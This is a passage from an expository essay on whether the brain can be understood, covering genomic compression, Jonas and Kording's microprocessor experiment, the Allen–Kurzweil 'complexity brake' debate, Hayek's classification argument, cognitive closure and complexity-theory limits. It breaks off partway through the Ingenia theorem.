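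A small network with 1,973 parameters could generate a large one that recognised 94% of new digits before it was trained. Full training gave about 98%, and guessing would give 10%. When the generating network had only 613 parameters, accuracy was still 79%. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed by a factor of about 3,500 kept nearly all of its skill.

These results support the premise that a short set of rules can specify a large network that works from the start. They don't show that compression by a factor of 580,000 would work for a brain. The tasks were simple, and the main results on a harder one, teaching a simulated cheetah to run, used compression by a factor of only 4.9. Rules learned from digits also failed to help the network learn to recognise clothes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes later work in which the rules set probabilities for each connection's strength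 instead of a fixed value. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found no loss of performance from a strict bottleneck, though only on two small tasks.

### Short designs that are hard to find or follow

The fourth step, from a short design to one that people can find, is the weakest. A short rule can have unpredictable consequences. Rule 110, for example, applies to a row of cells that are each black or white. At every step, a cell becomes white if it and its two neighbours are all white or all black, or if only its left-hand neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes black. Eight bits specify the rule, yet mathematicians have proved that, from a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. It follows that no method can determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear.

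Someone who had the brain's growth rules might be in the same position. Hiesinger, in *The Self-Assembling Brain*, argues that the information in a brain can only unfold through a process that takes time and energy, with no shortcuts. Lillicrap and Kording are more hopeful, because engineers understand and improve the short code that produces networks, even though they cannot follow how the trained networks work. They recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain learns before trying to explain what it has learned.

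The length of a design is also a poor guide to how hard it is to discover. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's count, quadrillions of individuals to produce genomes that fit in less than a gigabyte. Engineers can search more cleverly than evolution, and researchers can study the finished brain, but neither advantage comes from the genome being short. Researchers took decades to find the 100 lines of code that define an object-recognising network, although that program is thousands of times shorter than Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

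Researchers at Cognizant have begun to work backwards from the wiring by training growth rules to reproduce data on connections in the mouse brain. The genome itself has been less help. Biologists had nearly all of its sequence by 2003, but Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist, told Quanta Magazine that it is "embarrassing" how little they know about where its enhancers are and which genes they control. Kurzweil expected people to understand the brain's basic principles by about 2030, and cited the sequencing of the genome as an example of accelerating progress. Novella points out that sequencing was unusual in that the last tenth was no harder than the first. Myers complained that Kurzweil had never measured how much people already knew about the brain or how much they still had to learn, and a figure of 25 million bytes doesn't measure either.

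## What would count as understanding the brain

Nobody can measure how much people still have to learn about the brain without first deciding what understanding it would mean. People use the word for at least five achievements:

1. Predicting behaviour, or saying what a person or a circuit will do next. Lynn's models do some of this when they predict one neuron's activity from the activity of others.
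2. Controlling behaviour, or changing what the brain does in an intended way. Anaesthetists reliably make patients unconscious, although scientists still disagree about how the drugs do it.
3. Building a working copy, a machine that does what the brain or some part of it does.
4. Knowing the principles, in an account short enough to hold in mind, which lets someone ignore most of the detail. The economist Friedrich Hayek called this an "explanation of the principle".
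5. Knowing every detail, down to each neuron and connection and what it does.

Optimists usually mean understanding the brain's basic principles. Kurzweil expected people to grasp these by about 2030, and Lillicrap and Kording look for a compact account of the brain's anatomy and learning rules. Pessimists more often mean understanding every detail. Thwaites and colleagues, for example, doubt that anyone will soon have a complete mathematical description. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, asked twelve neuroscientists whether people will ever understand the brain. One replied that we will never "fully" understand it, because nobody can currently imagine its complexity. Another, Mark Walton of Oxford, thought neuroscience might explain some building blocks, such as our appreciation of music, but suspected that it could offer little useful insight into how great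 novels come about.

Someone can, without contradiction, expect scientists to discover the brain's principles within decades but never to understand it in full detail. Some of the disagreement therefore disappears once each side says which kind of understanding it means. The remaining disagreement is about whether the brain has principles that can be stated briefly at all, and whether neuroscientists' methods would find them.

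### An experiment on a chip that engineers understand

Neuroscientists can't easily tell whether their methods lead to the right account of the brain, because nobody knows the right account. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are electronic switches. That team had then used the wiring diagram to build a simulation that tracked the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games.

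Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play, so they recorded ten seconds of each game starting up. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second.

They also knew what a good answer would look like. A processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. It then reads the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A method would have succeeded if it had led someone towards this account.

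They first analysed the wiring, using an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections. It divided the transistors around the registers into several groups, including one that stores information and others that mostly invert a signal. The groups reflected real patterns in the circuit, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how the chip computes.

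Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by studying animals or people who have lost it. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Doing this to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while doing it to any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, which one game happens to need in its first moments and another does not, so someone who did not know the chip might wrongly conclude that it contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

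For the next tests, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike. They compared each transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the pixel the chip had last displayed, much as researchers compare a neuron's firing with what an animal sees. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they showed was directly involved in setting it. The apparent link to brightness probably came from differences between stages of the game.

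They then looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs fired almost independently, yet a model that treated all 64 as independent failed badly at predicting how often many of them fired together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in real neurons and often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. But transistors produce it through very simple interactions, so researchers can learn little about the mechanism from the pattern.

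Brain scanners and many electrodes pick up the combined activity of a whole region. When Jonas and Kording averaged the transistors' activity over parts of the chip, they got rhythms that looked much like brain recordings and differed from region to region, but these were by-products of the computation. They also tested whether one region's past activity helped predict another's, a method known as Granger causality. It correctly linked the circuits that decode instructions to the registers, and the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also suggested that two independent parts of the decoder communicate during *Donkey Kong*, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during *Pitfall*.

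Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals that changed over time, and compared these with 25 signals that engineers know to be important. Some of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that marks whether the chip is reading from or writing to memory. These findings were correct, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they already had the list of 25.

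They give several reasons why none of this recovered the chip's organisation. Starting up a game uses many functions at once, so their recordings did not isolate any single one. The reduction to six signals could detect only patterns that add together, but transistors also combine their inputs in other ways. The methods also did not look for parts built out of smaller parts, which is how engineers design a processor. A theory would have helped most, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

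Jonas and Kording had every detail of the chip from the start, a working copy that predicted every voltage, and the ability to alter any part of it. They still could not work out the principles by which the chip operates. Their experiment therefore counts against the hope that enough data will produce understanding without further ideas. It doesn't show that the principles are beyond understanding, since undergraduates learn them.

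### Whether the result carries over to brains

One reply is that a competent neuroscientist would not work like this, and Jonas and Kording agree that they used the methods naively. Laboratory researchers start from hypotheses, combine several methods and design tasks to engage one ability at a time. If the chip had repeated a single sum, disabling its transistors could have shown which ones do the adding. But nobody knows how to make a brain do just one thing. Even the simplest laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* treats the experiment as a warning about inferring the processes behind behaviour by examining the processor, which is a reason to study the behaviour itself more closely.

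Another reply is that a chip is unlike a brain. A neuron has thousands of inputs, while a transistor has only a few terminals. Neurons work slowly but in huge numbers at once, and evolution produced the brain without a plan. Jonas and Kording answer that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip also behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can reach every part of it.

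However, Jonas and Kording concede that large mammalian brains are much more specialised than processors. A general-purpose processor can run any game, so no transistor has a job related to the content of *Donkey Kong*. In brains, damage to particular regions takes away particular abilities, such as speech, in similar ways from one person to the next. Studies of damage therefore probably tell neuroscientists more about a brain than similar studies revealed about the chip. Jonas and Kording would still call a map of which region does what only a first step, because it doesn't explain how any region does its work.

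The chip also has a hierarchy of parts. Nobody knows whether the brain does, as Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out. If it doesn't, even a method that worked on the chip might fail on the brain. Jonas and Kording similarly argue that if the brain is simple, someone may guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, but if it is not, guessing and testing may never find the right model.

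### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that understanding the brain is a task that slows down as it goes on. Their essay in *MIT Technology Review*, "The Singularity Isn't Near", was an attack on Kurzweil, who had predicted that around 2045 machines would so far outrun human intelligence that nobody could foresee what followed. He called this event the singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks the argument into steps, which come to this:

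1. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware.
2. The software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists will not understand the brain in enough detail by 2045.
4. Nobody will be able to copy a brain by then either, because even a good scan would not show how the parts behave.
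5. AI researchers are far from building an equivalent from scratch, and their progress is not speeding up.
6. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves mainly support step 3 with what they called the complexity brake, which they thought slowed AI research too. In the central passage, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They expected the brain to be an extreme case because evolution and experience have refined each of its circuits individually, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors. Closer study therefore keeps revealing more variation, and understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more". They added that big discoveries come irregularly, so nobody should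 expect the smooth acceleration that Kurzweil's date required.

The argument is about understanding in detail. A good theory can replace many separate facts, so new detail does not always make a subject harder. A reader of Kling's post gave the example of Newton, whose laws simplified a world that had seemed hopelessly complex. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity that nobody had known about. Both are fair, because physicists found many new problems after Newton but can still predict an orbit from two short laws. The brake could slow efforts to know every detail of the brain without slowing efforts to understand its principles.

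Recent work on mapping brains partly fits both sides' expectations. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) report that the first wiring diagram of *C. elegans* took about ten years, whereas a later team completed eight in two years, a rate forty times as fast. Data collection has accelerated, as Kurzweil would have expected. But the maps have also revealed the kind of complexity Allen and Greaves predicted, including perhaps more than a thousand types of neuron in the fruit fly and human axons that form knots. After four decades, Jain and Lichtman write, nobody has combined the worm's genes, development, wiring and behaviour in one account.

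Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Allen and Greaves's essay cited only a 2001 article and did not engage with the book's arguments. Kurzweil answered the claim that evolution refined every circuit individually with his argument from the shortness of the genome. That argument covers only inherited structure, and Allen and Greaves had also mentioned the environment.

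Other critics rejected step 4. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that people can scan and simulate a system they do not understand, and that scanners were improving exponentially. Allen and Greaves had tried to counter this argument by saying that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. In *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that a detailed enough emulation of a bird's body would fly. He said that engineers a century ago built aeroplanes because they found it easier to work out the principles of flight than to emulate birds, but that this doesn't mean people must understand the principles of a brain before they can emulate one.

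Hanson's version of the argument is more careful than Cannon's. He later told the science writer John Horgan that engineers would need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why this works at higher levels of organisation (Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*). Allen and Greaves also thought that a copy needs knowledge of how the parts behave, so the remaining disagreement is about how hard that knowledge is to get. Cannon's evidence on this was weak. He pointed to advances in functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen over blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons, so it cannot show what a single cell does with its inputs.

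### What has happened since 2011

Events have gone against step 5. Engineers built highly capable AI systems by training large neural networks on data, without a theory of how the brain works. The design of these networks goes back to what researchers knew about the cortex in the 1960s, as the neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts noted in a 2020 essay for Nautilus, but he also described the networks as crude approximations of real brains. Nobody had to work out the "basic science of cognition" that Allen and Greaves thought must come first.

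In 2015 AI Impacts judged that the essay could not settle the matter, because people with at least as much expertise disagreed and nobody had comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Such measures now exist for AI, and METR has found that the length of tasks models can complete is growing exponentially, which contradicts step 5. The forecast for 2045 cannot be checked yet, but the argument for it has failed because it needed all three routes to be closed.

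What they said about neuroscience has held up better. In 2019 Christof Koch, chief scientist of the brain research institute Allen had founded, said "We don't even understand the brain of a worm", according to the Allen Institute's *5 unsolved mysteries about the brain* (2019). He meant *C. elegans*, although researchers had already mapped its roughly 7,000 connections. Nobody has a measure of progress in understanding brains comparable to METR's for AI, so it is hard to say whether the work is slowing down, as the brake implies, or is merely slow. But the success of AI doesn't count against the brake in neuroscience, because engineers built AI without first understanding the brain.

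### Lichtman's "No"

The Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman has mapped more brain tissue than almost anyone, and he doubts that people will ever understand the brain as a whole. When Guitchounts asked him for the Nautilus essay whether a complete connectome would give a full understanding of the brain, he immediately said no.

Guitchounts asked this question because of his own recordings of how the visual parts of rats' brains respond to movement. They came to 48 terabytes, or 116 billion printed pages, and his written account of them took fewer than two dozen pages. A complete map of a mouse's brain would need two exabytes, about 40,000 times the size of his dataset, and he could not see how anyone would turn that into a story a person could follow.

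Lichtman explained his answer by asking what it would mean to understand New York City. The obstacle is that too much happens there at once for anybody to hold in their head, not that data is lacking, and nobody reaches a point where they can say they now understand the city. He thinks the same is true of the brain, with its millions of simultaneous events, and that language describes such things poorly because it puts one idea after another. He also said that a dog's brain is only a little smaller than a person's, and that nobody expects dogs to understand everything.

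He did not mean that the work is futile. He suggested that neuroscientists first describe the brain, as astronomers describe the sky with the Hubble telescope, and then form hypotheses. He also expects practical benefits. Schizophrenia, for example, has no known marker in the brain, and he suspects that its cause lies in the wiring, where a good description might reveal it. Guitchounts was not satisfied, because every description leaves something out, and a scientist must already understand something to know what to leave out. He recalled Jorge Luis Borges's story of an empire whose mapmakers, always wanting more detail, finally made a map as large as the empire.

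In a podcast interview, Lichtman went beyond pessimism about knowing every detail (Carroll, in *Jeff Lichtman on the Wiring Diagram of the Brain*). He defined understanding as having a compressed version of something complicated, so that a person who has the gist no longer needs the details. He suggested that the brain may have no compressed version. "If there were, the brains would've been simpler," he said. If he is right, knowing the principles and knowing every detail are the same task, so the optimists' goal is not the more modest one.

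His reason is not convincing, however. Evolution keeps whatever works and cannot remove every unnecessary complication. Lichtman himself said in the same interview that the brain was not designed to be understood and only has to work, and his article with Jain describes some of evolution's changes as inelegant "kludges". A system full of kludges is not the simplest that could do the job. A description of what a circuit does can also be much shorter than the circuit. For example, "It adds two numbers" fully describes an adder's purpose. The brain might still resist compression, as its store of learned facts probably does, but researchers have to find that out region by region.

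### When people know every number

Jain and Lichtman now propose to change the definition of understanding. They would count a circuit as understood if scientists can simulate its activity accurately, predict what happens when cells or connections are damaged, and generate artificial wiring diagrams that nobody can tell from real ones. These tests have the advantage that anyone can check the results, but scientists could pass them without finding the principles behind the circuit. Jain and Lichtman think evolution has left brains hard to reduce to a simple model that a person could work out by hand, so they want to rely on AI.

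A trained neural network is an example of what this definition allows. Its engineers know every number in it, can copy it perfectly and can change any connection to see what happens, yet people still argue about whether anybody understands it. Lillicrap and Kording would accept an understanding of the short code that produces it. Jonas and Kording wrote in 2017 that researchers had made progress in understanding networks that classify images, but that more complex ones were still completely opaque. Lichtman told Guitchounts that if someone built a machine with the wiring of a human brain, its workings would be as mysterious as those of deep learning.

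Yet an engineer could pass all three of Jain and Lichtman's tests on such a network in an afternoon without any idea how the network does its job. Running the network simulates its activity exactly. Running it again with some connections deleted shows the effects of damage. Training it several times from different random starting points produces new sets of connections that are statistically like the old ones.

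One defence of the definition is that its tests are much harder to pass for a brain, where scientists have to work from incomplete data. A successful simulation would show that they had found which features of a neuron matter and which a model can ignore, and that is a principle of a kind. But Jain and Lichtman expect AI models to infer many of the quantities that the maps leave out, such as synapse strengths. A model might infer them correctly while the scientists using it learn very little about why the circuit works.

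This would be enough for many purposes. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug will stop seizures needs a reliable prediction more than a theory. Someone who wants to know how brains produce thought would have a second system to explain, though one far easier to experiment on. Guitchounts hopes that machines will eventually find the patterns in brain data and explain them to people. That can work only if the brain has patterns that fit into an explanation a person can follow, which Lichtman doubts.

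## Whether a mind can understand itself

Lichtman's comparison with dogs suggests that people may not be clever enough to understand the brain. The paradox, in a well-known quip, is that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. If that is right, a cleverer species could not understand its own brain either, because that brain would be more complicated.

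People often credit the quip to the wrong man. Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it*, for instance, gives it to Emerson W. Pugh, an IBM engineer born in 1929. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to a 1977 book by the engineer's brother, George Edgin Pugh, who used it as a chapter epigraph and said in a footnote that he was quoting his father "around 1938", when the engineer would have been about nine. The father, the physicist Emerson M. Pugh, is the most likely author, although the date depends on his son's memory, and by 1980 some writers were crediting the biologist Lyall Watson.

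### Hayek's argument from classification

Hayek, the economist who coined the phrase "explanation of the principle", argued for much the same conclusion. Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, finds an early version of the argument in a 1943 essay. Hayek wrote it against psychologists and philosophers who wanted to describe human action in purely physical terms, without words such as "idea" and "purpose". He worked the argument out in detail in *The Sensory Order* (1952).

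His theory of the mind treats the brain as an apparatus for classifying. Two events seem alike to a person if the nerve impulses they cause set off the same further impulses. From this he argued as follows:

1. To explain something is to build a model of it in the brain, and building a model is a way of classifying many elements at once.
2. An apparatus that classifies must be more complex than anything it classifies.
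3. So no mind can fully explain anything as complex as itself.
4. Nor can it fully explain a single one of its own processes, because each mental event gets its character from its relations to all the others.

The second step depends on how he measured complexity. He counted the "heads" under which the apparatus classifies an object, and the different classes to which the apparatus can respond. An object with ten yes-or-no features comes under ten heads, but the features can combine in 2^10, or 1,024, ways, so an apparatus that treats each combination differently needs 1,024 responses. He gave the simpler example of a machine that sorts objects by length, where each object has one length but the machine must respond to many.

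Hayek's conclusion applies to someone else's brain as much as to one's own, since both are equally complex. His argument therefore depends on how complex the brain is, not on self-reference.

Hayek thought a mind could explain the principle on which it works, but could not explain itself in full. Someone may understand how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a constant speed, yet be unable to say exactly how fast a particular clock will run before it is built. People may also know exactly how waves form and still never predict the shape of one wave on the ocean. Hayek thought that with most things people could keep adding detail until the explanation fits the particular case, but that they could explain only the principle on which the brain works. They would therefore always need mental terms to talk about what people do.

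The quip leaves out Hayek's concession that a more complex brain could explain ours, though not itself. He also allowed that people who knew the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that reproduced a brain's action and predicted what it would do. As with a calculator, they would know only that the machine's results followed from the principles built into it. Hayek therefore left room for the kind of understanding that Jain and Lichtman propose, in which scientists rely on an accurate simulation.

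### Whether the classifier has to be more complex

In his second step, Hayek counts the object's features but the apparatus's possible responses, and the number of responses is bound to be larger. The gap disappears if both are measured in the same way. For example, a panel of ten on-off switches has ten features and 1,024 possible settings. A second panel of ten switches can record any of those settings, and it is no more complex than the first.

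Hayek could answer that a model has to do more than record. He held that it must also represent how each element would behave in many other situations, which seems to require much more capacity. A model that listed every situation separately would need that capacity, but a short rule can cover them all, as Rule 110 does for its rows of cells. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given enough space and time, so a very simple system can work out the behaviour of one far more complex than itself. The quip holds only if a system's ability to model other things grows in step with its complexity, and Rule 110 suggests that it may not. Below some threshold of complexity a system can model almost nothing, and above it the main limits are memory and time.

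Another of Hayek's examples has the same weakness. Suppose the largest number a calculating machine can show is 999,999,999. Pairs of different numbers can add up to that total in 500,000,000 ways, to the total below it in 499,999,999 ways, and so on. The number of sums the machine can do is therefore too large for its display, and Hayek concluded that nobody could use the machine to work it out. But the series adds up to exactly 500,000,000 squared, or 250,000,000,000,000,000, which has 18 digits, so the machine could show it in two halves of nine. If sums of any length count, the answer has about 35,000 digits and would fill the display about 4,000 times. In either case, someone with the machine and a pencil could find the answer, because the display limits only how much the machine can show at one time.

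Hayek is right if complete knowledge means a full record of the brain's own current state. A memory of N bits can be in 2^N states, and a part of it with fewer than N bits has too few states to represent each one differently. A brain that held such a record would have no capacity left for anything else, unless its state happened to be highly repetitive.

A brain has room to store its own design. At one bit per synapse, it could hold the 6.2 billion bits of the genome at least 16,000 times over, which leaves plenty of space for the unknown amount of information added by the cell that reads the genome. A person's intake is a tighter limit than storage. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, it would take about 20 years just to read the genome. Anyone who is to understand the brain will need a much shorter account, so success depends more on whether one exists, which Lichtman doubts, than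 on whether the brain is studying itself.

### One mind or many

The quip also moves from what one brain can do to what "we" can do, and science is the work of many people over a long time. They write down what they find and divide the work, so nobody has to hold all of it at once. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins used the example of a ship whose crew share the job of running it. In *Comments on Butos and McQuade*, Koppl (2025) writes that nobody on board has full knowledge of the ship, yet the ship responds reliably to its position, the wind, its fuel level and its engine temperature. Koppl thinks it reasonable to treat the whole ship as the knower.

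Hayek's argument about the brain concerns what a single brain can explain, even though his best-known idea in economics is that the knowledge an economy uses is always scattered across many minds, in pieces that often contradict each other.

If the world's eight billion people divided up one brain, each would have about 11 neurons to track, and together they might keep a complete account that no single person could store. But that account would not show anyone how the neurons produce a thought. Koppl defines knowledge as reliably acting appropriately in a class of cases, and by that definition the ship has a great deal of it. His definition fits prediction and control better than it fits a grasp of principles, which somebody has to hold in mind. Dividing the work among many minds therefore weakens Hayek's limit on knowing every detail, but it does less to help a person understand why the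 whole brain works.

Hayek's argument can also be tested on simpler brains. It does not rule out people understanding the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system is far simpler than theirs. If the main obstacle were that the brain is studying something as complex as itself, neuroscientists should have understood the worm long ago, but Koch admitted that they have not. Whatever makes the worm hard to understand presumably makes the human brain hard to understand too, and it has nothing to do with the limit Hayek described.

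### Concepts of the wrong kind

Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, compares Hayek with the philosopher Colin McGinn, who argued in 1989 that people will never solve the problem of how the brain produces consciousness. McGinn called this limit "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it, as a monkey cannot form the concept of an electron. The two men reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Hayek thought the brain has too many relations for a brain to represent. McGinn thought human concepts are of the wrong kind, and that the missing explanation need not be complicated.

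McGinn assumed that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness. People can look for this property by introspection or by observing the brain. Through introspection they learn about their experiences, but not about how these depend on the brain. When they observe the brain, they learn about matter arranged in space, and the concepts they invent to explain their observations are also concepts of matter in space. He concluded that neither method leads to the property.

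The linguist Noam Chomsky had earlier divided the questions people ask about themselves into problems, which they have some idea how to approach, and mysteries, which remain as obscure as when they were first asked. He counted the structure of people's knowledge of grammar as a problem, and how they choose what to say as a mystery. He liked the example of a rat in a maze. The rat can learn many patterns of turns, but not one that follows the prime numbers, because it has no concept of a prime. Adding more rats or keeping better records would not help. So the reply from division of labour, which works fairly well against Hayek, does not work against Chomsky or McGinn.

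The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to them in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He pointed out that the monkey is not baffled by electrons, because it cannot understand the question, whereas people do understand questions about consciousness and free will. Chomsky himself had stressed that anyone who knows a language can, in principle, understand an unlimited number of its sentences. Dennett argued that one of all the possible books of short, grammatical English sentences must contain the best possible solution to these problems, and that people could read it.

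The reply shows that animals are a poor model for human limits, but it does not prove that people have none. People can parse a sentence without having the concepts needed to understand it. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", for example, is grammatical but makes no literal sense. Readers of Dennett's imaginary book might follow the grammar of every page and still not see why it solved anything.

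Marsh reports a related objection from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who thinks it incoherent to suppose that people could not even understand what would count as a solution. Marsh thinks this objection does not apply to Hayek, because an explanation of the principle at least tells people why they cannot reach the full explanation.

McGinn's claim about observation is the more vulnerable part of his case. Physicists explain what they observe with curved space-time and quantum states, which nobody has perceived. McGinn can answer that physicists reached these ideas by extending concepts of ordinary objects, and that no such extension leads from objects to experience. The dispute is hard to settle because people who have not answered a question cannot tell whether they ever could.

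McGinn's argument covers only consciousness. Marsh describes a thought experiment, which Hayek took from the physicist Kenneth Mees, about a scientist deaf from birth who watches someone play the violin. The movements seem pointless at first, but the scientist could eventually detect the vibrations and work out the science of acoustics. Hayek concluded that deaf people can never learn everything that hearing people learn from experiencing sound directly. If McGinn is right, neuroscientists may be in a similar position. They could not explain experience, but they could still explain how brains store a memory, tell two faces apart or move a hand.

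### Describing oneself and predicting oneself

Hayek also made a claim that does depend on self-reference: "The whole idea of the mind explaining itself is a logical contradiction." A complete picture of the world would have to include the picture itself, which would have to include a picture of the picture, and so on without end.

Computer programs are a counterexample, because a program can print its own complete text. The trick works in English too. Consider the instruction:

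Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out the same instruction, including the quotation. It doesn't need to contain an endless series of copies, because its words appear once as an order to follow and once as text to copy. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, now called the recursion theorem. For any program that does something to a text, there is another program that does the same thing to its own text. A program can therefore measure its own length or check itself for errors. A complete self-description involves no contradiction, provided it describes the fixed design and not every passing state.

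Self-prediction is different, because no machine can predict every program's yes-or-no answer before the program gives it. If such a machine existed, then by Kleene's theorem someone could write a program that hands the machine its own text, waits for the prediction and gives the opposite answer. The physicist Seth Lloyd applied this kind of reasoning to decisions in *A Turing test for free will* (2013). *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes his result that any general method for finding out what a decider will decide must sometimes take longer than the decider does. People can't in general know their decisions in advance without going through a process at least as long as deciding.

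The result is about methods that work for every decider, and some deciders are easy to predict. Lloyd counts a thermostat as a decider, and anybody who can read its dial knows what it will do. The result also doesn't rule out predicting a person from outside. A fast enough computer could forecast someone's choice and keep the forecast secret so that the person couldn't defy it. Dempsey, in *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind*, goes further than Hayek and denies that any machine could predict a mind, because tiny differences in its starting state would grow as they do in the weather. That may be true, but it limits forecasting in general, not knowledge of the principles.

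According to Marsh, Hayek regarded his limit as a general case of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have instead used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote a book on Gödel and the mind, saw no obstacle like Hayek's. In a passage quoted in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*, he compares understanding how brains work in general to understanding how car engines work in general, and distinguishes this from understanding one brain in every detail, especially one's own.

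Only the second of Hofstadter's aims for self-understanding is impossible. Nobody can store a full record of their own brain's state inside that brain, or reliably foresee every decision they will make. An account of the brain's principles requires neither, and Hayek believed he had sketched one in the same book.

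## Whether working out the brain is a computationally intractable problem

Finding the principles on which the brain works could take too long to be feasible, even though self-reference doesn't make it impossible. Several researchers have used computational complexity theory to try to prove that it would take too long. Some of their theorems are about building a machine that behaves like a person, and others are about explaining how a brain or an artificial network produces its behaviour. Nearly all of them are NP-hardness results or something close to them.

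### What an NP-hardness proof establishes

The standard example is the satisfiability problem. A solver receives a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and has to find out whether some choice of true and false meets all of them. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but with n statements there are 2^n choices to search. For 100 statements that is about 10^30, whereas fewer than 10^18 seconds have passed since the universe began, as Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) point out in *How hard is cognitive science?*

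A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) gives the example of finding the shortest route between two towns. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the size of the map, but navigation software finds the shortest in a number of steps that grows only as the square of the number of places.

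NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving every case of it would also give a quick method for every problem in NP. Satisfiability and hundreds of other problems are NP-hard, and nobody has found a quick method for any of them despite decades of study. Most experts believe that none exists (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Researchers show that a new problem is NP-hard by finding a reduction, which is a quick way to turn any case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one. A quick method for the new problem would then solve the old one quickly too.

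A proof that a problem is NP-hard applies to the problem in general, and some cases may still be easy. If each condition mentions only two statements, satisfiability can be solved quickly. Take the condition "A is true or B is true". If A is false, B must be true, which may determine whether C is true through another condition. The solver tries one value for A, follows the consequences, and switches to the other value if they contradict each other. If both values fail, there is no solution. With three statements in a condition, ruling out one still leaves a choice between the other two, and the choices multiply. Knowing that satisfiability is NP-hard therefore isn't enough to tell whether a particular list of conditions is hard to satisfy.

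### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim of this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so a machine with a human-like mind is possible in principle, but they argue that nobody can make one in practice by training it on data.

Their argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method at no cost, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Dr Ingenia can also collect as many examples as necessary of situations and of what people do in them, without errors or bias. If the task is intractable even under these conditions, they reason, it must be at least as hard for real engineers. They call it AI-by-Learning. Given a number K and a way of drawing examples from a distribution D (which fixes how often each pair of situation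 and behaviour occurs), the engineer must find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is the program's response, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the score that random guessing would get. If people might do 10 of 1,000 possible things, for example, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat this by a margin ε(n), where n is the length of the description of the situation. This standard is very low. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that either.

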